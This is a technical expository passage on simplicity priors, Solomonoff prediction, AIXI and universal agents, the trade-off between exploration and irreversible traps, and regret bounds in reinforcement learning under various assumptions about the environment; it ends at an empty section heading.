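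Goldblum and colleagues tested language models directly for a preference for simplicity. They generated number sequences from formulas built out of addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position $i$. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to the sequence's first 30 digits. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's weights do. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did.

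GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, so the researchers repeated the test with untrained networks. They set the parameters of GPT-2, an earlier model, at random a million times and had it produce ten bits each time. They measured a string's complexity by the length of its repeating block, so 0000000000 scored 1 and 0101010101 scored 2. Low-complexity strings appeared exponentially more often than high-complexity ones, and trained copies of GPT-2 showed an even stronger preference.

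But repetition is only one kind of simplicity. A short program can print the binary digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating block, and this test gives no reason to think that an untrained network would favour them. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind both models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

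Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of networks that compute yes-or-no functions of yes-or-no inputs. When the researchers set the parameters at random, the probability of getting a function fell with its complexity, measured by Lempel-Ziv compression, roughly as Solomonoff's weights do. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating this preference for simple functions as a stand-in for a universal one. He considers it one bias, and thinks researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

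One possible mechanism comes from a 2024 proof that Ebtekar and colleagues cite. In wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unknown whether this bias extends to all short programs. In some systems, certain simple patterns are also very unlikely to appear. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that predictions based on complexity were only 63% accurate for one simple type of machine.

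GoogLeNet, a small vision network, does better than the larger ViT on small sets of pictures and worse on a large one. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two networks' outputs and penalised reliance on ViT, so the combined system used ViT only where it improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. This system did well on both small and large sets. They conclude that a designer can keep a wide range of explanations available and still prefer the simple ones, without choosing a different network for each amount of data.

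### Simple in which language?

The prediction of another zero depended on an invented language in which the program that prints zeros forever took 10 bits and the program that switches to ones after ten zeros took 18. In another language, these lengths might be reversed, and Solomonoff's method would then give a 99.6% probability that the eleventh bit is a one. Neth calls machines that use this second kind of language "gruesome", and argues that the theory offers no principled reason to prefer natural machines.

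The standard reply is that any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. The interpreter has a fixed length, so changing the language changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a constant. In the gruesome language, the endless run of zeros has an 18-bit program, so the predictor makes at most 18 mistakes on it instead of at most 10. But a less convenient language might need an interpreter of 100,000 bits, and a bound of 100,010 mistakes is useless to someone who has only 1,000 observations. Sterkenburg notes that for any fixed sequence, we can choose two languages that make the difference in its complexity as large as we like.

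Ebtekar and colleagues add that any probability distribution over data amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code. So advice to prefer simplicity rules out no distribution until someone chooses the code.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes the method reliable. The halving argument requires only that the true program have positive weight. Any mixture that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis will eventually predict well, even if its weights are unrelated to program length. On this view, Solomonoff's theory supports including many hypotheses, which is much weaker advice than Occam's razor.

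The weights still matter early on. Because they can add up to no more than one, at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of a thousandth or more. Every universal predictor therefore has to favour a small number of hypotheses at the start, and its early mistakes depend on which ones. Sterkenburg replies that an argument for favouring particular hypotheses looks much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

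### What a computable predictor has to leave out

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because it would have to identify every program that will ever print the observed data, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually print more. Solomonoff suggested treating the method as a "gold standard" that practical systems approximate, for instance by stopping each program after a time limit.

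Neth argues that this undermines the usual answer to the problem of languages. Predictors based on different languages almost surely come to agree as the data grow, but only because each gives positive probability to every computable sequence. Putnam's construction shows that every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way, and then they may never agree. They may even move towards complete disagreement while seeing the same data. A defender therefore can't claim both that the choice of language stops mattering and that the method is usable. This is a strong objection to calling the method objective, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants an approximation that predicts well on the data at hand.

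Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks how much a computable predictor can cover if it has unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence, in his sense, if it makes no more mistakes after some point. His theorem is that if a computable predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then

$$K(p) \geq n - c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends only on the programming language.

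Suppose a predictor takes 500 bits. Putnam's sequence, in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, takes perhaps 20 more bits to generate, so its complexity is at most 520 bits. The predictor always gets this sequence wrong, so no 500-bit predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits. A predictor that can must take at least about 980 bits.

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses zero will learn any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with only zeros. Learning every sequence up to a given level of complexity, however, requires a complex predictor.

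Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. It stores the exact count of programs, of up to $n$ bits, that keep producing output forever. It runs all the short programs side by side until that many have produced enough output, then follows one that matches the data. Modern hardware could store such a predictor, since a gigabyte is eight billion bits, but the count is hard to find because no algorithm can compute it for every $n$. Legg also shows that, above a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. A short, elegant algorithm that learns everything fairly simple is therefore impossible, and a designer who wants that much range has to put a lot of information into the predictor.

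### Measuring simplicity from what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism and change what simplicity is measured against. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other information needs the whole play. Someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, and someone with internet access needs only a command that downloads it. Someone who already has a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". The length of the shortest instructions for getting the play therefore depends on what the reader already has.

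Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a learner its information vantage point. Mathematically, this is a string $q$ that every program can read and whose length doesn't count toward the program's own. It can contain software, scientific data or a snapshot of the web. It can also contain interpreters, so a program written in an unusual language needs only a pointer to the right one. This removes the large constants for anyone who has the interpreter. The choice of language still matters somewhat, because the learner needs a base machine to read $q$, but the researchers argue that people can agree on one that keeps the remaining constants small.

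Their main theorem compares the universal predictor that uses $q$, written $M^q$, with any rival predictor $\mu_p$ that runs a program $p$. It measures performance by log loss, which charges a predictor $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one costs nothing. For every data string $x$, including one that an adversary has chosen,

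$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \leq MI^q(p:x) + c.$$

The term $MI^q(p:x)$ is the amount of information $p$ contains about the data $x$ beyond what is in $q$. It is roughly the number of bits by which having $p$ shortens the description of $x$.

Suppose a specialist program for predicting dust contains a family's calendar for next year, which shows when the dog will be indoors. The program can beat a universal predictor by up to the number of bits of information the calendar gives about the dust, plus the constant. If the designer adds the calendar to $q$, the specialist loses that advantage. A million random bits in a specialist's program would not help it, because they contain no information about the dust. An older, weaker bound depended on the complexity of the specialist's whole program, including irrelevant bits.

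A second theorem covers attempts to invent a better rival. A short program that can read $q$, even if it also uses random numbers, can't be expected to produce a predictor with much more information about the data than the program's length. If all physical processes are computable, including an engineer's thinking, then engineers can pass on useful information they have but can't create more.

Ebtekar and colleagues also use these results to answer Goldblum and colleagues. They agree that real data and neural networks seem to share a simple structure, but ask what the simplicity is relative to. They also object that past success can't ultimately justify expecting more of it, since the counting argument applies to sequences of tasks too. Their own guarantee avoids this problem because it is weaker. If the data have no pattern, $M^q$ will predict badly, but so will every rival that doesn't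 already contain information about the data.

This weakens one argument for designing a specialist, since any information built into it could also be built into a generalist. It doesn't affect the argument about computing resources, because $M^q$ has unlimited time. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more of the time. It can compete with every rival that is both short and fast, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the rival's length and could be a factor of about $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit rival. A specialist with no extra information might therefore do better because it can answer in time.

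The guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving 60% to one outcome and 40% to the other. If the predictor has to name a single bit each time and we count its mistakes, $M^q$ is wrong every time on some sequence. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time on that sequence, though neither rule contains any information about it. No program can generate the sequence, so the earlier bound on mistakes doesn't apply, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that anything like it would arise naturally. But they acknowledge that many real settings require an agent to commit to one action, as when a robot has to choose a direction at a junction.

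## Agents designed for every computable environment

Acting is far harder than predicting when the task class contains every environment that a program could compute. An agent sees only the result of the action it took, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. The agent's action may also change everything that happens afterwards, while a predictor's guess doesn't affect later bits.

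*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) considers environments in which only one of a very large number of actions earns a point. Suppose the cleaning robot has to open a cupboard with a fixed 20-bit code. If a screen showed the right code after each attempt, the robot would make one mistake. Without the screen, it has to try codes one at a time, and whatever order it uses, it could fail 1,048,575 times before finding the right one. A good predictor makes at most about $K$ mistakes in an environment of complexity $K$, but an agent may make about $2^K$. Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents depends on complexity alone.

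### Two doors

The robot can keep trying codes, but in another of Hutter's examples it gets only one try. It stands in a hallway with two doors that lock behind it. In one world, the left door leads to rooms where it earns a point every night, and the right door leads to a shaft where it earns nothing and can't climb out. In the other world, the doors are swapped. The shaft is a trap, meaning a situation with low reward that the agent can't escape through any later action.

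An agent that knows which world it is in earns 365 points a year. An agent that doesn't know must choose before it gets any evidence. If it goes left with probability $p$, it expects $365p$ points a year in one world and $365(1-p)$ in the other. In at least one of them, it therefore expects to earn at least 182.5 points a year less than the informed agent, forever. A better learning algorithm or a faster computer wouldn't help. The robot that searched ten rooms for dust lost at most nine points, but only because it could leave a clean room.

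Both worlds have very short programs, so the class of all computable environments contains both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that for any agent, this class includes an environment in which the agent's regret grows in proportion to time.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's AIXI is the best-known design for a universal agent, an idealised agent meant for every computable environment. It extends Solomonoff's prior to environments that respond to the agent's actions.

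AIXI begins with a mixture. Each environment $\nu$ gives a probability to the percepts $e$ (observations and rewards) that follow a series of actions $a$. The mixture adds these probabilities up, with more weight on environments that have shorter programs:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

As percepts arrive, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After a history $h$, the weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(h)/\xi(h)$. Suppose only two environments matter, a 10-bit one in which the dust usually falls in the kitchen and a 12-bit one in which it usually falls in the hall. Their starting weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. If the robot then sees something that had a 10% chance in the kitchen world and a 50% chance in the hall world, the weights become 44% and 56%.

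AIXI then considers every possible plan, including how it would react to each future percept, and takes the opening action of the plan with the highest expected reward under the mixture. For tonight alone, the hall looks better. But a plan covers later nights too, so AIXI may visit a less promising room if the information is worth enough. To keep the total finite, later rewards usually count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of, say, 0.9, the value of a policy is

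$$V = (1-\gamma)\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

in expectation, which also lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, in its discounted form, is the average value of a policy $\pi$ under the same weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^\pi_\nu.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this sum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. If the two mirror-image worlds were the only candidates, AIXI would pick the door that is right in the world with the shorter program and would earn nothing in the other.

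No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter also describes a computable version that does at least as well, in a certain technical sense, as any agent with a program of up to $l$ bits that takes time $t$ per step. It needs time of order $t \cdot 2^l$, so it slows down exponentially as $l$ increases, like the computable approximation to universal prediction.

### Judging an agent from where it stands

Hutter thought it unfair to count endless lost reward against an agent for one uninformed choice, and fairer to ask whether the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average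 over time shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, which allows endless mistakes as long as they become rare.

Both versions are lenient. A robot at the bottom of the shaft counts as optimal under either, because nothing it could do there would earn more. Even so, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong version in all computable environments, for any computable discount function.

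To follow the proof, suppose the kitchen earns half a point a night and the cellar earns nothing. A strongly optimal policy has to settle on the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, spending three nights in a row in the cellar cuts the value from 0.5 to at most 0.36, so after some date the policy must never stay there that long. Now suppose a second house is identical until that date, but afterward the third consecutive night in the cellar, and every later consecutive night there, earns a full point. Because the policy never stays long enough to earn this reward, its observations are the same in both houses. Its value in the second house therefore remains at most 0.5, while going to the cellar and staying there is worth 0.81.

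The argument fails for policies that make random choices, because they can explore infinitely often even as their chance of exploring falls towards zero. AIXI makes no random choices, so it can't be strongly optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly optimal, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. In terms of the robot, the agent again earns half a point a night in the kitchen. In the cellar it earns nothing until some unknown night and a full point a night from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the cellar never yielding points, 1/4 to its yielding them from the start, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later dates.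 Trying the cellar on the first night, and returning to the kitchen if it yields nothing, has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries the cellar on night 100 and earns nothing, the probability that it will never yield points rises to 102/103. Another visit is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stays in the kitchen for good. If the cellar starts yielding points on night 200, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

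### A prior that never washes out

In that example, the agent stopped because its evidence was discouraging. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a universal prior can prevent exploration from the beginning and make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always clean the kitchen", and any ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. The moment the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it zero reward forever. Because $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the class that AIXI considers. Now choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and build a new mixture:

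$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

This still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is as universal as the original.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. No observation can favour one over the other, so their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ however long the agent runs. If it deviates, the part of the mixture that comes from $\nu$ contributes nothing and the part from $\xi$ contributes at most its weight. Deviating is therefore worth at most

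$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

As long as $\xi$ predicts a value greater than $\varepsilon$ for following $\pi$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI will follow $\pi$ until that predicted value falls to 1% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the prior that causes this behavior the dogmatic prior. Under it, an agent that earns a point for each correctly predicted bit could keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

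The bias behind this behaviour is small by the usual measure. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the language that produces the dogmatic prior needs only about seven extra bits to run a program written in the ordinary language. In sequence prediction, seven extra bits lead to at most about seven more mistakes, because the data keep arriving and eventually outweigh the prior. But an agent may never see the data that would correct it, because it would have to take actions it doesn't take. AIXI learns the true value of the policy it is following, such as staying in the kitchen, but it can remain permanently wrong about what leaving would earn.

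This also undermines the Legg-Hutter measure as an objective score. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, we can choose a language that brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum on a test that uses another. Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider these languages unnatural, but as with Solomonoff's method, nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which languages are natural.

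Pareto optimality is a weaker standard. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, including one that always makes a robot spin. Suppose another policy does better than spinning in some environment. At some point in that environment, the two policies must act differently after the same history. We can then construct an environment that repeats this history and afterwards gives a point every night if the robot spins at that moment, and nothing otherwise. The other policy does worse than spinning there. This environment is in the class because its program only has to store a finite history and one action, so spinning is Pareto optimal.

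### Exploration and its price

If AIXI explores too little, designers can make it explore more. Lattimore and Hutter's own agent has a fixed list of environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $k$ it also has a $1/k$ chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log k$ steps, which adds up to roughly a hundred exploratory steps in the first million. With ordinary discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, but like AIXI it is uncomputable.

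A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current weights and following the best policy for that environment for a while. It then updates the weights and draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of any countable class that contains the true one. The dogmatic prior can't trap such an agent permanently, because every environment that remains possible keeps some chance of being drawn.

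But learning this way can sacrifice a lot of reward. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, a house has a kitchen that reliably yields 0.99 points a night and a thousand other rooms, one of which yields 1 point while the rest yield nothing. Over a thousand nights, an agent that maximises its expected reward stays in the kitchen and gets 10 points less than it would have in the best room. Thompson sampling searches about 500 rooms and loses about 500 points. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) reports a similar delay in small experiments with simplified universal agents on a ten-by-ten grid with a single source of reward. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the reward in the first 50 steps, while a Bayesian planner based on AIXI began collecting reward much sooner.

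Optimism is another remedy. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe an agent that always acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that still fits its history. If that environment is the wrong one, either the agent gets the promised reward anyway or it sees a contradiction and crosses the environment off. For a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments, the agent's shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$ on at most

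$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln\left(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\right)}{\gamma-1}$$

steps. With ten environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum total reward, that is about 230 steps. The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, so it provides no limit for an infinite class.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, an agent that meets even the strong standard in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more it expects an expedition to change its beliefs, the more likely it is to take it. Only a finite amount of information is available under its prior, so its exploration gradually dies away, but only after it can predict the results of any course of action.

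In a world with traps, those courses of action include the fatal ones. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that every strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to reach anything that could destroy it. They assume only that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever.

Suppose the agent has stopped trying the cellar stairs. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. An agent with a guarantee in every computable environment can't ignore that possibility, so it must keep trying anything it has endless opportunities to try. If the stairs have a 1% chance of wrecking the robot each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 1%, and it would keep trying after that. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could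 fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although he couldn't rule it out and might have been missing something wonderful.

In this light, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable. They suggest the more modest goal of eventually earning at least as much reward as a mentor, such as a human, would. Their agent, Mentee, lets the mentor explore when it expects to learn enough from what follows. It is guaranteed to reach this goal and to need the mentor less and less. The guarantee depends on the mentor avoiding the stairs, whether through knowledge or by luck. The designers thus supply knowledge of the world through the mentor instead of the prior.

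### Worlds that contain the agent

AIXI also has a problem that more exploration wouldn't solve. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class that AIXI was designed for.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Such an agent forms beliefs about whole universes that include the agent's own behaviour, and it predicts its actions along with its percepts. For its predictions to become accurate, it must start by giving the true universe a positive probability, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains agents that predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs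 that can themselves consult the device.

These agents can cooperate in cases where, under standard theory, they should not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

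When several embedded agents interact, they converge to a state in which each one's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Their beliefs about the results of actions they never take may still be wrong, so a bad prior could keep them from trying something better. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a grain-of-truth condition for a different design, an agent that predicts its own future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. This agent can get arbitrarily close to strong asymptotic optimality, but to do so it takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, which would be dangerous in an environment where one wrong action can do irreversible harm.

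### Broad without being universal

These results don't favour narrow agents in general, because how hard a class is to learn depends on which environments it contains, and especially on whether any two look identical until the agent makes a choice it can't take back. The two-door class is impossible to learn even though it contains only two environments, while a class of a billion houses in which every door opens from both sides doesn't have this problem. Leike and Hutter note that even a Bayesian agent without extra exploration becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in one large class without traps, if its horizon keeps growing.

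Lattimore and Hutter show that a construction like Putnam's also works against any deterministic computable policy, however specialized, because some computable environment rewards only the actions the policy doesn't take. But such an environment is roughly as complex as the policy, and they see little sign that the world is adversarial in this way. Someone designing a robot for many kinds of houses can exclude such environments, along with houses where a robot is punished forever for leaving the kitchen.

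A broad agent can also start with information about its environment. Hutter observes that once an agent's history contains most of this information, bounds such as $2^K$ depend only on the remaining complexity. If a note on the cupboard gives 15 of the code's 20 bits, the robot needs at most 32 attempts instead of about a million. Records of what happened to other robots can also help, and a robot can learn about the shaft from them without ever having fallen into it.

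Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, therefore needs a qualification for systems that act. More time doesn't help an agent that has fallen down a shaft. If a trial can be fatal, the data about it have to come from someone else's trials, from a warning, or from what the designers already knew.

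## What assumptions about the environment buy

Designers who assume an environment has no shafts or other traps can often prove much stronger guarantees than any that hold in every computable environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, have worked out how much each of several assumptions helps.

### A lock with ten steps

Suppose a combination lock has ten steps, with four possible actions at each. The agent earns a reward only for the full combination and gets no sign of progress before then. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, as many as for the 20-bit cupboard code, and again the agent can only try them one at a time. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that no better method exists in general. For any learning algorithm, some deterministic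 environment with $A$ actions and $T$ steps requires about $A^T/2$ attempts for an even chance of finding the best policy. For this lock, that is about 524,000 attempts.

A light that comes on after each correct step would work like the lamp in the eight-leaf tree. With the light, the agent makes at most three wrong guesses per step, so it opens the lock within 31 attempts, and in 16 on average. The light doesn't change the number of possible locks, so it doesn't improve the bound that Sunehag and Hutter proved for optimistic agents, which depends on that number.

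Seeing its own state can give the agent the signal it needs in place of a reward. Here, the state is the agent's position in the sequence or the fact that the lock has jammed. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound of $S \cdot A \cdot T$ steps for an optimistic algorithm in deterministic environments, where $S$ is the number of states. With eleven states, that is 440 steps, or 44 attempts. The difference grows quickly with the length of the lock. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test lock with ten actions and a hundred steps, which random search opens with probability $10^{-100}$. For a plain lock of that size with visible positions, the same bound gives about 1,010 attempts.

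The agent also has to use what it sees. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when an optimistic agent returns to a familiar state, it tries an action that is new there, because that action might lead to more reward. An agent that instead acts at random some of the time gains almost nothing from seeing its position. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that such an agent needs about $2^H$ attempts on a lock with $H$ steps, even with only two actions.

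Sometimes the agent does need a reward at every step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) constructs a two-step task in which the agent already knows how its actions change the state. If the agent sees the reward for each step, it can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, where $d$ is the dimension of the reward function, but if it sees only the total reward, the number of attempts grows exponentially with $d$.

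*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) covers the cases in between. A judge divides an attempt of $H$ steps into $m$ segments and labels each one yes or no. The regret bound contains a factor of $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and the paper proves that an exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable. If $H r_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 7 with five.

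### Getting back from anywhere

A robot that runs continuously, with nobody to reset it, needs some assurance that its mistakes aren't permanent. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot can get from any state to any other. They define the diameter $D$ of an MDP as the smallest number such that, for every pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most $D$ steps on average, so a trap makes the diameter infinite.

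With $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm's regret after $T$ steps is at most about

$$D S \sqrt{A T},$$

and no algorithm can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{DSAT}$. (These bounds and the ones below leave out constant and logarithmic factors.) Both grow with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the robot earns at most one point per step in a house with 100 states, four actions and a diameter of 20. After a million steps, the lower bound on its loss is about 89,000 points, or 9% of the maximum. The upper bound is four million points, which is more than the robot could lose. This bound becomes informative only after 16 million steps.

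Later algorithms closed most of this gap. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) follows other recent work in replacing the diameter with the "span", the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward under the best policy. The span is never larger than the diameter. An efficient algorithm from 2024 achieves the best possible growth rate, but its guarantee takes effect only after $\text{span}^{10} S^{40} A^{20}$ steps. If the span is 20 in the house above, that is about $10^{105}$ steps. The 2026 algorithm needs about 1.6 billion steps, or 80 million if it is given the span.

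Knowing a limit on the span helps the agent decide when to give up. Suppose a robot earns half a point per step in the kitchen and could earn a full point per step in a room behind a stuck door. Each push opens the door with probability $\varepsilon$, which may be zero. If the robot knows that the span is at most 50, it can rule out doors that need more than 50 pushes on average and soon stop trying. Without that knowledge, it can never be sure that the door is sealed. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses a similar example to prove that no efficient learner without prior knowledge can keep its regret logarithmic in time when the diameter is infinite. In the paper's experiments, regret grew logarithmically for an algorithm that knew a limit on the span and as $\sqrt{T}$ for one that didn't.

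### Starting again every morning

Many theorists avoid the problem of getting stuck by dividing the agent's life into episodes of $H$ steps, after which the environment goes back to the start. If an episode lasts a day, a robot that falls down a shaft loses at most the rest of that day, because someone carries it home at night. Assuming such resets restricts the conditions in which the agent can be used.

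For a finite MDP with episodes, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an algorithm can keep its regret over $K$ episodes to about

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 K},$$

which matches the lower bound. Since the total number of steps is $T = HK$, this equals $H\sqrt{SAT}$. A house with four times as many states therefore doubles the regret. The same algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

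Goldfeder and colleagues argue that better performance requires assumptions about the class of problems. The assumptions here still allow infinitely many MDPs with 100 states and four actions, including models of houses, board games and factory lines. A single algorithm has this guarantee in all of them.

An algorithm with a broad guarantee can still do better in easy environments. Zhang and colleagues show that when the results of actions are almost certain, the part of their algorithm's regret that grows with the number of episodes nearly disappears, even though the algorithm isn't told that the environment is predictable. Zamir and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that run without resets. But they also show that no algorithm can fully make up for not knowing the span. In the worst case, the part of an agent's regret that comes from getting started grows in proportion to the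 span if the agent knows it, and at least with the square of the span if it doesn't.

### Features in place of states

Finite MDPs become unmanageable when the state has many parts. If a floor has 40 tiles, each dusty or clean, and the robot can be on any of them, there are $40 \times 2^{40}$ states, or about 44 trillion. The robot will never visit most of them, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others.

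A linear MDP makes this possible. The designer supplies $d$ features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that describe each state and action, and assumes that

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s'), \qquad r(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_i.$$

The agent knows the features but not $\mu_i$ or $\theta_i$, which are the same for every state and action. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, 2019) proves a regret bound of $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. When the environment never resets, *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chae and Lee, 2024) gets a bound of $d^{3/2}$ times the span times $\sqrt{T}$. A low-rank MDP has the same structure, but the agent has to find the features itself. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement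 Learning* (Steier, 2026) reports that the number of episodes needed is still polynomial in the rank, which plays the role of $d$.

Steier's survey also gives the rates needed to compare the finite and linear cases. Suppose the robot on the 40-tile floor has four actions and 100 steps per episode, earns at most one point per step, and should end up within five points of the best policy. Treating the floor as an ordinary finite MDP takes

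$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{18}$$

episodes. If 40 features are enough, the linear bound gives

$$\frac{d^3H^4}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{11}.$$

At one episode per second, the assumption cuts the time from about 220 billion years to about 8,000, which is still too long to be useful. The linear bound is lower only when $d^3H$ is less than $SA$, so it can be worse for small problems. In the ten-step lock with visible positions, $SA$ is 44, but $d^3H$ would be 80 with only two features.

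The assumption that 40 features are enough is also strong. The formula builds the probabilities of all next states from the same 40 components $\mu_i$. If each action leads to one definite next state, 40 components can produce at most 40 different next states. A robot that cleans one tile at a time can reach trillions, so even an ordinary, predictable floor violates the assumption badly. The linear model suits environments in which chance mixes a few typical outcomes, such as a shop where every customer is one of a few types.

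### When the agent can't see the state

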